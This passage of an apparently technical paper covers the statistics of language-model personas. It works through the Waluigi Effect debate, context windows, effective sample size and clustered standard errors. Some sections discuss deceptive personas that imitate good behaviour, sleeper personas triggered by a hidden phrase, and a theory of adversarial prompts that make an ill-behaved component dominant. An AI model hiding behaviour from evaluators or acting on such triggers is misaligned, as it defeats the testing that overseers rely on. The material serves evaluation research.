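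One conversation therefore supports very different predictions about its next turn and about a fresh context. After 200 turns of A, an observer can be practically certain that turn 201 will be A, but should give B a probability of 1/6 for the first reply in a fresh context. If the conversation included a B, the probability of B is 1/2 for the next turn and 1/3 for a fresh context. Similarly, an afternoon with a polite assistant is strong evidence that its next reply will be polite, but only weak evidence that other people's assistants are polite.

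### The Waluigi dispute

The running example comes from an argument about whether long conversations must go wrong. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* (Nardo, 2023) starts from the same description of a language model as a mixture of characters. It calls the character that developers want a *luigi* and its opposite a *waluigi*, after a video-game hero and his rival. In the post's example, a prompt shows a chatbot called Bob agreeing that croissants are terrible. Bob may really hate croissants, or he may secretly love them and be hiding this from a tyrannical government, as a character in a novel might.

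Nardo argued that waluigis are attractor states, and that such a conversation, if long enough, will always reach one. At any step, the waluigi may do something that the luigi never would, such as praise a croissant, and the luigi's weight then falls to zero permanently. No behaviour can rule out the waluigi, because it is pretending to be the luigi and can do whatever the luigi does. Nardo linked this asymmetry to the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average log-likelihood ratio in favour of one distribution over another when the first produces the data. In the running example, the divergence of the steady persona from the variable one is $\log 2$ per turn, so evidence for the steady persona builds up gradually. In the other direction the divergence is infinite, because a single B rules out the steady persona.

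As evidence, Nardo cited published chats with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, in which it turned rude and never became polite again.

Commenters found the error. A small chance of collapse at every step makes collapse certain only if the chances don't shrink too quickly, and here each well-behaved reply lowers the chance of collapse at the next step. One commenter illustrated this with what is now the running example, in which the luigi is the steady persona and the waluigi is the variable one. Just over half of conversations get through ten turns without a B, and almost all of those never contain one. If the chance of B stayed at its first value of 1/4, only 5.6 per cent would get through ten turns without one.

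Nardo replied that the commenter "might be right about the maths" but defended a narrower claim, that the luigi's weight can only grow slowly and can always fall back, while the waluigi's can jump to 100 per cent in a single token and stay there. This describes the example accurately, but it doesn't make the waluigi the more likely outcome. The martingale property means that the rare large jumps towards the waluigi exactly balance the frequent small steps away from it.

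Another commenter questioned whether the mixture should include a character that behaves well forever. The chance of never seeing a B depends heavily on this. Suppose that instead of two personas there is a continuous range, with every probability of B from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. The chance of $m$ answers of A in a row is then $1/(m+1)$, which goes to zero as $m$ grows, so a B is certain to come eventually. But a B need not mean a collapse. A persona that answers B once in a thousand turns will go back to A straight afterwards, and almost all of its conversation will look well behaved.

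The Bing chats can't settle the question either. A rude reply is strong evidence of a rude character, so an ideal mixture also predicts that a chat will usually stay rude once it turns rude. To settle the question, we would need to know how many chats never turn rude, and we can't estimate that from chats that people shared because the chatbot misbehaved.

### The context-window reply

Commenters offered a stronger defence, pointing out that a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. The limit is called its *context window*. When a conversation exceeds this limit, software has to drop some of the text, usually the oldest, along with any evidence in it.

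One commenter worked this out for a window of ten replies. Suppose that the waluigi always answers B after its first B, because it no longer has a reason to pretend. The model can use only the last ten replies, so the waluigi's weight never falls below 1/1025, however long the run of A answers. Each further turn has at least a 1 in 2,050 chance of a B, so a B is certain to appear eventually. About half of the conversations still without a B will produce one within another 1,420 turns. After the first B, the window always contains a B, so the luigi can't return.

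The example restores Nardo's conclusion, but it depends on two assumptions. One is that the waluigi stays in the open. In the original example, the waluigi keeps choosing between A and B at random, so ten A answers in a row will eventually push the last B out of the window. The model then behaves as it did before the B. On average, it takes about 2,050 turns to give the next B, then about 2,046 turns for a run of ten A answers to clear the window again, and this cycle repeats forever.

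The other assumption is that the window is short compared with the time the waluigi takes to answer B. With a window of 50 replies and a waluigi that answers B half the time, the average wait for a B is about two quadrillion turns. A waluigi that answers B less often is a more serious problem. If it does so only once in a hundred turns, a window of 100 A answers reduces its weight only from 50 to 27 per cent, and the average wait for a B is then about 370 turns.

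Nardo accepted the correction and agreed that a limited window favours characters that a short text can reveal, but also wrote that "the waluigi transitions aren't inevitable". A model can get stuck in other ways, such as by repeating the same words forever. In a follow-up post, *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, Nardo gave a toy model with two tokens, one friendly and one unfriendly. Once an unfriendly token is in the window, the waluigi prints only unfriendly tokens. Whatever the starting text, the window eventually contains only unfriendly tokens. Nardo added that waluigis are not the most likely states for a model to get stuck in, and that a longer window makes such states harder to leave because it holds more evidence. Real networks give every token a nonzero probability, so none of these states is strictly permanent.

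The follow-up also warns against confusing the observer's probabilities with the model's own. In the ten-reply example, the model's weight on the waluigi stays at 1/1025, but an observer who understands the window should be almost certain that a B will eventually appear.

### What sets the speed

The in-context posterior moves at a speed that depends on how different the personas are. After $m$ replies, the log odds of persona $k$ against persona $l$ are

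$$\log\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_l} + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \log\frac{P_k(x_j)}{P_l(x_j)}.$$

If persona $k$ is writing, each term of the sum is on average the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $P_k$ from $P_l$. The number of turns needed to reach given odds is therefore roughly the required change in log odds divided by this divergence. In the running example, a conversation with the steady persona goes from even odds to better than 99 to 1 in seven turns. If the variable persona answered B only once in fifty turns, the same change would take 228 turns.

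Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, built a theory of manipulation on this relation. They split a model into an ill-behaved component with starting weight $v$ and a well-behaved component with the rest. They call the components $\beta$-distinguishable if each new sentence by the ill-behaved one adds more than $\beta$, on average, to the log odds in its favour. An adversary who writes sentences in the ill-behaved style can then make that component dominant with a prompt of roughly

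$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1}{v}$$

sentences, plus a term for how complete the change has to be. Because the length depends on the logarithm of $v$, even a very small weight offers little protection.

To find realistic values, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the chat version of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, to be disagreeable, and used it to represent the ill-behaved component. They estimated $\beta$ at about 20 and the ratio $\log(1/v)/\beta$ at about three sentences, close to the length at which the original model's behaviour changed. Their estimates of $\log(1/v)$ ranged from 18 to 30 across the two behaviours they tested. A value of 18 corresponds to a starting weight of about one in 66 million, so an observer would need roughly 200 million fresh draws to have a 95 per cent chance of meeting such a persona at least once. These weights are rough because, as Wolf and colleagues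 acknowledge, a fine-tuned copy is not a real component of the original model.

"Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models" treats the user's text and the model's text differently. If a user asks for a racist statement and the model refuses, the refusal becomes part of the context and strengthens the well-behaved component. The more the model has written, the more misaligning text the paper's theorem therefore requires from the user. The user's text also makes the conversation harder for an observer to interpret, because it changes the in-context posterior without being a draw from the model. If a conversation turns bad after the user writes three hostile sentences, it shows that the model can produce a bad persona, but not that it often starts with one.

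Real replies also carry much more evidence than a single A or B. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measures the surprise of each token, meaning its negative log probability under a model, in text written in character by three role personas. The opening tokens were far more surprising with a plain prompt than with a prompt that named the role, but the gap shrank over the next several dozen tokens. The paper tentatively explains this as the model's posterior moving from the Assistant to the role. If so, a few sentences can be enough to settle the persona, and the first reply may provide nearly all the evidence about the weights that a conversation can give.

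### Measuring the update

For a closer test, experimenters can control how much evidence the context contains. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, did this with a model of two hypotheses, a target persona and everything else. After $N$ examples of the target persona's answers, their formula for the log odds of that persona is

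$$\log o = b + a s + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The constant $b$ is the log odds at the start, and $\gamma$ sets how much each example counts. The term $as$ represents *activation steering*, in which experimenters add a vector to the network's internal state to push it towards a behaviour. In the formula, a push of strength $s$ changes the starting odds. The exponent means that each further example can add less evidence than the one before. In an ideal mixture whose personas answer each question independently, $\alpha$ is zero and every example counts equally on average. With $\alpha = 1/2$, a hundred examples would carry only ten times as much evidence as one.

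They tested the formula mainly on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They used five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a given statement. The in-character answer was yes for half of them and no for the rest, so that a model that merely tended to say yes would not appear to have the persona. They filled the context with up to 128 questions and in-character answers, then measured the probability that the model would answer a new question in character.

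This probability rose slowly at first, then steeply, then levelled off. Steering towards the persona moved the steep part to smaller numbers of examples, and steering away had the opposite effect. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants to the data for some steering strengths and predicted the results for the others. The predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.98, averaged over the five personas. Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the target persona should overtake the alternative,

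$$N^* = \left[-\frac{as + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

and these predictions correlated with the observed crossing points at 0.97.

The fit is good evidence that the log odds move as the formula describes, but it doesn't show that the model contains two personas with these weights. The formula treats the probability of an in-character answer as the probability of the persona. That is a mistake unless the persona always answers in character, as is reading a misalignment rate as the persona's weight. Bigelow and colleagues also fitted averages over many contexts rather than single conversations, and considered only two hypotheses at a time. Their formula also needs diminishing returns, which is a departure from the simplest mixture, where answers are independent given the persona.

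If the formula holds, an observer can also estimate a persona's starting weight by adding measured amounts of evidence for that persona, finding where the behaviour changes, and working back to $b$. This could work for weights far too small for fresh draws to detect. But the estimate depends on the assumed form of the curve, and the observer needs to know in advance which persona to look for.

### Evidence that a reader can't see

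Turns that seem unrelated to the persona can still carry information about it. *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes* (Radmard, 2025) describes experiments that showed this. The experimenters prompted a model to be either well behaved or harmful in one area, such as medical advice, and had it answer questions in that area. They then asked it nonsense questions, such as "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?", and recorded the odds of it answering yes rather than no.

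The odds differed between the two personas. For each area, the experimenters selected the questions that best separated the personas and paired each with the answer that the chosen persona favoured more than the other persona did. They then put these pairs into a new context, without the persona prompt or the advice, and asked about safety again. They measured the effect by comparing the model's probabilities for prepared aligned and harmful replies, with random yes-or-no answers as the baseline.

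In Mistral Small 24B, answers from the harmful persona made harmful replies more likely in every area tested, including areas that the original prompt had not mentioned. Results were weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where only the answers collected after medical advice had a reliable effect in all areas. The two versions of the new context differed only in their answers to the same questions. According to *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, this design distinguishes between inference from the context and *subliminal learning*, in which a model acquires traits by training on text that seems unrelated to them.

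In one result that does not fit the simple account, the nonsense answers had the opposite effect on Mistral when the experimenters removed the persona prompt before collecting them but left the dangerous advice in place. Radmard suggests that the model may have taken on a defensive persona in reaction to advice it couldn't explain, but nobody has tested this.

The effect is probably weaker in ordinary chats. The experimenters chose the most revealing questions, and they measured changes in probability rather than how often the model gave harmful replies. Still, the experiments show that a model's in-context posterior can change in response to text that a human reader would find uninformative, so harmless filler questions between measurements may change the posterior being measured.

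### Personas that wait for a trigger

In reply to the A-and-B example, Nardo raised a harder case. Nardo argued that training would already have removed any waluigi that shows itself half the time, and that the remaining ones would be deceptive from the start, each triggered by its own phrase.

Suppose a *sleeper* persona has starting weight $t$ and the steady persona has the rest. The sleeper behaves exactly like the steady persona until the user writes a certain phrase, after which it always answers B. Without the phrase, both personas give every reply the same probability, so any record is equally likely for every value of $t$ and the observer's posterior equals the prior. With a uniform prior, the 95 per cent upper bound on $t$ is 95 per cent before any sampling, and it stays there however many fresh contexts or turns the observer samples without the phrase.

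The model's own weights on the personas don't change either. The divergence between the personas is zero, so no amount of good behaviour makes the sleeper less likely, and after 10,000 good turns the phrase will still produce a B with probability $t$. If a persona makes small slips at first and then becomes a perfect imitator, its weight falls for a while and then stops falling. One of Nardo's commenters suggested something similar, that the luigi's probability might rise only to 0.8 and stay there.

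Once the observer knows the phrase, both kinds of sample become informative again. If every fresh context contains the phrase, the share of B answers estimates $t$, and 200 answers of A would put the upper bound on $t$ at 1.5 per cent. In a single conversation, the observer can use the phrase to find out whether that conversation has the sleeper. If the answer is still A, the upper bound falls only to 78 per cent, because the observer has again seen one draw.

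Some triggers occur only under certain sampling schemes. If a persona behaves well for exactly fifty turns, a longer conversation will expose it, but single replies from fresh contexts never will. Other triggers, such as the instruction about tags in Saxena's experiments, are hard to guess. An observer who doesn't know the trigger can vary the prompts widely, but the resulting bound covers only triggers that occur among those prompts.

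## How much many conversations of many turns are worth

Most real datasets fall between single turns from many fresh contexts and many turns from one conversation. A tester might run ten conversations of 100 turns, or 200 conversations of five turns, and report the share of replies that were rude. Both designs give 1,000 replies, but the first usually gives a much less precise estimate of that share.

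### Two sources of variance

Suppose the observer scores every turn, for example 1 for a B and 0 for an A. Persona $k$ has an average score $\mu_k$, and its scores vary from turn to turn with variance $\sigma_k^2$. The average over all personas is $\mu = \sum_k \pi_k \mu_k$. The variance of a single turn from a fresh context is then the sum of two parts:

$$\sigma_b^2 = \sum_k \pi_k (\mu_k - \mu)^2, \qquad \sigma_w^2 = \sum_k \pi_k \sigma_k^2.$$

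The first part comes from differences between personas, and the second from randomness within a persona.

Now take the average of $m$ turns from one conversation. The randomness within the persona averages out, so its contribution falls to $\sigma_w^2/m$. All $m$ turns share a persona, however, so the contribution of $\sigma_b^2$ stays the same. Separate conversations are independent, and averaging over $n$ of them divides both parts by $n$:

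$$\text{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nm}.$$

More turns per conversation reduce only the second term.

Two turns of the same conversation have covariance $\sigma_b^2$, because the persona is all they have in common. Dividing by the variance of a single turn gives their correlation, the *intraclass correlation*:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}.$$

In terms of $\rho$, the variance of the average is

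$$\text{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2}{nm}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

The fraction is the variance that $nm$ independent draws would give. Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the *design effect*. Dividing the number of turns by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent single-turn draws that would give the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

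As $m$ grows, this approaches $n/\rho$ and never exceeds it.

### Ten conversations of 100 turns

In the running example with $w = 1/2$, the steady persona's average score is 0, the variable persona's is 1/2, and the overall average is 1/4. The variance between personas is therefore 1/16. The variance within a persona is 0 for the steady one and 1/4 for the variable one, which averages to 1/8. So $\rho = (1/16)/(3/16) = 1/3$.

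Ten conversations of 100 turns are worth $1000/(1 + 99/3)$, or about 29 single-turn draws. The standard error of the share of B is 8.0 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for 1,000 independent draws. It is this large because the share of B depends almost entirely on how many of the ten conversations have the variable persona. If five do, the share will be close to 25 per cent. But about a third of the time, either seven or more will have it, which puts the share near 35 per cent or higher, or three or fewer will, which puts it near 15 per cent or lower.

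Even endless conversations would be worth only three draws each. Each has only one persona, but it is worth more than one draw because it leaves practically no doubt about which persona that is, which a single turn often fails to reveal. An endless conversation is thus equivalent to one labelled reply, which is worth three unlabelled ones when $w = 1/2$.

An observer who knows how both personas behave can reach this limit sooner. The best estimate of $w$ then uses only whether each conversation contains a B, since further Bs add nothing. The table gives the value of one conversation in single-turn draws:

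| Turns in the conversation | Using the share of B | Using whether any B appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The limit of $1/\rho$ draws per conversation depends on the behaviour being measured. If one persona always answered A and the other always B, $\rho$ would be 1, and a conversation of any length would be worth one draw. If one answered B 45 per cent of the time and the other 55 per cent, $\rho$ would be 0.01 and a conversation could be worth up to 100 draws, but only because a single turn would carry so little information about its persona.

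The value of $\rho$ also depends on the weights. In the running example $\rho = (1-w)/(2-w)$, which is close to 1/2 when the variable persona is rare. This affects safety tests for rare harm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) uses the reasoning behind the rule of three to show that excluding a 1 per cent harm rate takes 299 harmless results, provided that the trials are approximately independent. Suppose the harm comes from a persona with a weight of 2 per cent that gives harmful replies half the time. Then 300 fresh contexts will all look harmless with probability 5 per cent, but three conversations of 100 turns will all look harmless with probability 94 per cent, about the same as for six fresh contexts.

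### What the extra turns are good for

The extra turns help if the observer also wants to learn how each persona behaves. Wei and Nguyen (2021), in *Convergence of de Finetti's mixing measure in latent structure models*, proved how fast a Bayesian observer can learn both at once. In their setting, each sequence has a hidden source, given which its observations are independent. Their $m$, the number of sequences, is $n$ here, and their $N$, the length of each sequence, is $m$ here.

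Translated into conversations and turns, the theorem concerns an observer who knows the number of personas but neither their weights nor their behaviour. As the number of conversations grows, the observer's posterior concentrates around the truth. The error in the weights shrinks at least as fast as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(nm)}{n}},$$

and the error in the personas' behaviour at least as fast as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(nm)}{nm}}.$$

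The logarithms grow so slowly that they matter little. The error in the weights shrinks only with the number of conversations, while the error in the behaviour shrinks with the total number of turns. "Behaviour" means a fixed list of numbers for each persona, such as its probability of answering B. The conversations also have to be long enough to tell the personas apart.

The rate for the weights is expected, because even an observer who could see every conversation's persona would estimate $w$ with a standard error of $\sqrt{w(1-w)/n}$. The rate for behaviour comes from pooling the turns of all conversations with the same persona. Wei and Nguyen also show that, for most common types of distribution, no method can make the worst-case error in behaviour shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{nm}$. They don't claim that their rates are the best possible, because the two results measure error in different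 ways.

Suppose the observer in the running example doesn't know how often the variable persona answers B. Conversations of 100 turns or more still reveal which persona they have, so the standard errors are approximately:

| Design | Weight of variable persona | Its rate of B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 conversations of 100 turns | 0.16 | 0.022 |
| 10 conversations of 400 turns | 0.16 | 0.011 |
| 40 conversations of 100 turns | 0.08 | 0.011 |

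Quadrupling the number of conversations halves both errors, while quadrupling the turns in each conversation halves only the second. More turns also can't reveal the behaviour of a persona that never appears. Ten conversations, however long, will miss a persona with a weight of 1 per cent about 90 per cent of the time.

### Dividing a budget

If turns cost the same wherever they come from, and the aim is to estimate an average or a weight, the observer should take one turn from each of as many fresh contexts as possible. Several turns per conversation make sense when opening a conversation has a cost of its own. Let this cost be $c_0$ and the cost of each turn $c_1$, so that the whole study costs $n(c_0 + c_1 m)$. For a fixed budget, the variance of the average is smallest when

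$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_0}{c_1} \cdot \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}.$$

Longer conversations are worthwhile when opening is expensive or when turns of the same conversation are only weakly correlated.

Suppose that opening a conversation costs 8 cents, because the opening prompt contains a long document that the model has to process, and that each turn costs 1 cent. With $\rho = 1/3$, the formula gives $m^* = \sqrt{8 \times 2} = 4$. A budget of $10.80 would buy any of these designs:

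| Turns per conversation | Conversations | Total turns | Effective sample size | Standard error of share of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 4.0 points |
| 4 | 90 | 360 | 180 | 3.2 points |
| 10 | 60 | 600 | 150 | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 29 | 8.0 points |

The design with the most turns gives by far the least precise average, but it would still be the best of the four for studying a common persona's replies in detail. In practice, later turns often take more compute than early ones because the model has to process a longer text each time, which is a reason to prefer shorter conversations.

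The formula requires a value for $\rho$, which we can't estimate from single turns. A pilot study of, say, 30 conversations with three turns each would give a rough estimate. The average variance within conversations estimates $\sigma_w^2$. The variance of the conversation averages estimates $\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2/m$, so subtracting $\sigma_w^2/m$ gives an estimate of $\sigma_b^2$.

### Clustered standard errors

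Once the data are collected, an analyst can estimate the standard error of the mean score without knowing $\rho$. If all conversations have the same length, the analyst averages the scores within each conversation, takes the standard deviation of the $n$ averages, and divides it by $\sqrt{n}$. This is the simplest *clustered standard error*, which treats each conversation rather than each turn as the independent unit.

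Suppose the true share of B is 25 per cent and we sample ten conversations of 100 turns each. Six contain no B, and the other four contain 48, 53, 50 and 49, so the observed share is 20 per cent. Treating the 1,000 turns as independent gives a standard error of 1.3 points, which puts the true share almost four standard errors from the estimate. The clustered standard error is 8.2 points, which puts the true share well within one standard error of the estimate.

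*Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a formula for the standard error when conversations differ in length. For every pair of turns from the same conversation, the formula multiplies the two turns' deviations from the overall average. It sums these products, divides by the square of the total number of turns, and adds the result to the ordinary squared standard error. The square root of this total is the clustered standard error. If turns in the same conversation are uncorrelated, the products roughly cancel and the ordinary standard error remains. If they are perfectly correlated, each conversation counts as one observation. On three standard language model tests with questions in related groups, the clustered standard errors were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1 times the ordinary ones. At a ratio of 3.1, the questions gave about as much information as one-ninth as many independent questions would.

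Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, applied this correction to 7,500 conversations. In each one, a scripted user revealed a randomly assigned political identity to one of six AI systems, asked for its opinion on a topic, and pressed twice for a direct answer, which gave three scored answers. The main tables treat these answers as independent, and an appendix repeats every estimate with standard errors clustered by conversation. Clustering increased most of the standard errors for how far the systems' opinions moved towards the user's, but the main results held. This is unsurprising, because with three answers per conversation even perfect correlation would widen a standard error only by a factor of about $\sqrt{3}$, or 1.7.

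Clustering standard errors doesn't always make them larger. In the same audit, clustering lowered the p-value from 0.069 to 0.006 for a small effect on how often DeepSeek refused to answer questions about Catalan independence. Negative correlation between turns can cause this.

Clustered standard errors need a fair number of conversations. They tend to be too small when there are only a few or when one is much longer than the rest, and they can't be computed from a single conversation. The ordinary formula still gives a figure for one conversation, but the figure is misleading. If the conversation has the steady persona, every answer is A and the formula gives a standard error of zero.

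### Correlation that fades

So far, turns 1 and 100 have been as strongly correlated as turns 1 and 2, because one persona lasts for the whole conversation. If a model instead drifted between moods, nearby turns would resemble each other more than distant ones. A common model of this has correlation $r$ between neighbouring turns, $r^2$ between turns two apart, and so on. The number $r$ is the *lag-1 autocorrelation*, and $m$ turns of a long conversation are then worth about

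$$m\,\frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

independent draws.

This quantity grows with $m$ without limit. With a correlation of 1/3 between neighbouring turns, 100 turns are worth about 50 draws if the correlation fades in this way, but only 2.9 if it stays constant. The correction for fading correlation is useful when there are too few conversations to cluster, or when the observer wants to know about one particular conversation. It is unsafe for estimating an average over fresh contexts from one conversation, because a difference that lasts the whole conversation does not appear in the autocorrelation measured within it. In the running example, the answers within a conversation are either all A or independent coin tosses, so the autocorrelation measured there is about zero even though $\rho$ is 1/3.

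*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 exchanges from real conversations with chatbots and recorded whether the user questioned or disputed the chatbot's answer. The intraclass correlation was 0.21, so for estimating how often users do this, a conversation of any length could be worth at most about five exchanges from separate conversations. Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the previous one. Comparing exchanges only within the same conversation reduced this difference to between −3 and +8 points, depending on the method. Most of the apparent persistence therefore seems to come from some conversations having more questioning throughout. These figures describe users, and the correlation for a model's personas could be quite different.

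### Findings that disappear after correction

In *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, Schessl (2026) tested how much the choice of correction matters, using 202 conversations (11,639 exchanges) between four German-speaking users and four AI systems. Schessl computed 66 measures for the exchanges, such as how much the text's meaning changed from one turn to the next. A language model labelled each reply for three features, including whether it was manipulative. Schessl then ran 113 tests for correlation between a measure and a label.

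Schessl found 65 statistically significant correlations when treating every exchange as independent, after a standard adjustment for running many tests. Schessl then applied two corrections. The first accounts for fading correlation by replacing $r$ in the formula above with $r_x r_y$, the product of the lag-1 autocorrelations of the two series being correlated, $x$ and $y$. For example, with 200 turns and autocorrelations of 0.8 and 0.33, the effective sample size falls to about 116, and the p-value for a correlation of 0.15 rises from 0.034 to 0.11. The second is a *bootstrap* by conversation. It draws 202 whole conversations at random with replacement, recalculates the correlation, and repeats this 2,000 times to see how often the correlation changes sign.

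All 65 findings passed the first correction, but 30 of them (46 per cent) failed the second. The bootstrap also captures lasting differences between conversations, which were large. Differences between conversation averages made up 40 per cent of the variation in the manipulation label, whereas fading correlation of the strength measured for that label would produce about 3.5 per cent. One measure that accumulated over the conversation had a correlation of 0.186 with the manipulation label across all exchanges. After Schessl subtracted each conversation's average from both series, the correlation fell to 0.024.

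The 30 findings that failed are not necessarily false, because a corrected test also misses more real effects. Schessl set aside 36 conversations to check which findings from the rest would replicate. Of the 35 findings that passed correction, 10 replicated, compared with 2 of the 21 that only the uncorrected test supported. This suggests that the correction removes more weak findings than strong ones, but the groups are small, and one user supplied 79 per cent of the exchanges. When Schessl left that user out, the share of findings that failed rose.

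In three public collections of conversations between people, 0, 0 and 5 per cent of findings failed under the same procedure. Each collection had over a thousand conversations, and the labels showed little or no tendency to persist from turn to turn. In a fourth collection, of 133 counselling transcripts, resampling whole recordings instead of single utterances widened the confidence intervals by a median factor of 1.7, roughly the effect of discarding two-thirds of the data. The effect of ignoring clustering therefore varies a great deal between datasets, and analysts have to measure it in their own.

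### Fresh draws on the same prompts

Fresh contexts that share a prompt can also form clusters. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked seven open models to judge whether a given answer to a reasoning question agreed with a reference answer. They used 250 questions and three versions of the instructions, and collected ten separate ratings from each model for every combination, for 52,500 ratings in all.

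On the 150 questions from the easier part of the benchmark, the intraclass correlation between ratings of the same question was 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model and instructions. Ten ratings of a question were therefore worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the model with the least correlated ratings under the standard instructions, going from ten ratings to twenty would raise the number of independent ratings they were worth only from 1.81 to 1.89, and no number of ratings could raise it to 2. Across the whole study, treating the ten ratings as independent typically made standard errors 2.7 times too small.

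For one fixed prompt, ten fresh samples still count as ten independent observations. The correlation appears when an observer uses a few prompts to draw conclusions about prompts in general. Each prompt then has the same role as a conversation did earlier, and repeated sampling from it reduces only the randomness within that prompt.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* works through a case with the same $\rho$ as the running example. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, the variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6, so $\rho = 1/3$. Compared with one answer per question, two answers reduce the variance of the overall score by a third and four reduce it by half, but more answers can never reduce it by more than two-thirds.

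Haseeb and Tahir measured the medical model's misalignment rate from 1,344 replies, eight per prompt. If replies to the same prompt had an intraclass correlation of 0.5, the full set would be worth about 300 independent replies as evidence about similar prompts, and the standard error would be 2.6 points instead of 1.2.

A study may have both kinds of clustering at once. With $q$ prompts, $n$ conversations per prompt and $m$ turns per conversation, the variance of the overall average is

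$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{q} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{qn} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{qnm},$$

where $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance between the prompts' own averages. An analyst who wants to generalise to other prompts should therefore cluster by prompt, which also accounts for the correlation within conversations. If all the conversations start from one prompt, the first term stays at $\sigma_p^2$ however many there are.

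## Combining many long conversations to recover the mixture

Suppose the observer doesn't know how the personas behave. One model has two equally weighted personas, one that answers A with probability 0.9 and one that answers A with probability 0.1. Another model has a single persona that answers A with probability 0.5. The observer can't tell these models apart using only single turns from fresh contexts, because both models answer A half the time.

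Two turns from each conversation can distinguish the models. In the first model, both answers are A with probability $(0.9^2 + 0.1^2)/2 = 0.41$, compared with $0.5^2 = 0.25$ in the second. Two B answers are as likely as two A answers, so the turns agree in 82 per cent of the first model's conversations and 50 per cent of the second's. Twenty conversations would give about 16 agreeing pairs under the first model and 10 under the second, which is usually enough to tell them apart.

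### What one-step prediction loses

*Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling* (Mittal, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the same problem with two coins. Coin A is fair. Coin B always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which. The first toss of either coin is heads with probability 1/2, so forecasts for the two coins are the same for one toss and differ only for several, where coin B's first toss determines all the others. *One-step inference* uses only a model's prediction for the next outcome. In *multi-step inference*, the model generates an outcome, adds it to the context and continues, as it does in a conversation.

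Mittal and colleagues calculated what one-step inference loses. Suppose a model's predictions are correct, and compare two ways of scoring a sequence of $m$ outcomes. One predicts every outcome from the starting context alone, and the other predicts each outcome from all the earlier ones. On average, the second gives a higher log-likelihood, by

$$\sum_{i=2}^{m} I(x_i;\, x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

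Here $I$ is the *mutual information*, the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For coin A the difference is zero, and for coin B it is one bit for every toss after the first. For the model with two personas, the second turn contributes 0.32 bits.

This loss leads to worse decisions. Mittal and colleagues trained two small transformers to predict the rewards of two options and used them to make 100 choices by *Thompson sampling*, which draws a plausible average reward for each option and picks the option with the higher draw. The multi-step version generates many future rewards and averages them, leaving only uncertainty about the true average. The one-step version uses a single predicted reward, so noise keeps causing poor choices even when the averages are well known. Over 1,000 runs, multi-step inference reduced the reward lost to poor choices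 by up to 60 per cent. In another experiment, the model chose which data points to label next, and multi-step inference reached the same accuracy with nearly ten times fewer labels.

### How many turns each conversation needs

Two turns can show that a model has more than one persona, but they usually can't identify the personas. The first three mixtures in this table give the same probabilities for one turn and for two:

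| Personas (weight: chance of A) | A | AA | AAA | AAAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50: 0.9; 0.50: 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.365 | 0.328 |
| 0.39: 1; 0.61: 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.394 | 0.391 |
| 0.32: 1; 0.36: 0.5; 0.32: 0 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.365 | 0.343 |
| 1.00: 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |

The first two mixtures start to differ at the third turn. The clearest difference is in the share of three-turn conversations with exactly two A answers, which is 13.5 per cent for the first mixture and 4.9 per cent for the second. The third mixture matches the first until the fourth turn.

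For replies of only two kinds, we can find the required number of turns by counting. Assume that turns are independent given the persona, and let $p_k$ be persona $k$'s chance of answering A. The probability that $j$ turns of a conversation are all A is the $j$-th *moment* of the mixture:

$$M_j = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, p_k^{\,j}.$$

The moments determine the probability of every pattern of replies. For example, A followed by B has probability $M_1 - M_2$. Conversations of $m$ turns therefore provide m numbers, $M_1$ to $M_m$. The mixture has $2K - 1$ unknowns, made up of $K$ chances and $K - 1$ weights, since the weights sum to 1. Conversations with fewer than $2K - 1$ turns therefore give fewer equations than unknowns.

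This many turns is also enough. Suppose that two mixtures, each with at most $K$ personas, have the same moments up to $M_{2K-1}$. Together they involve at most $2K$ different chances of A. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the weights that the two mixtures give to the $i$-th of these chances. Since the moments agree and each set of weights adds up to 1,

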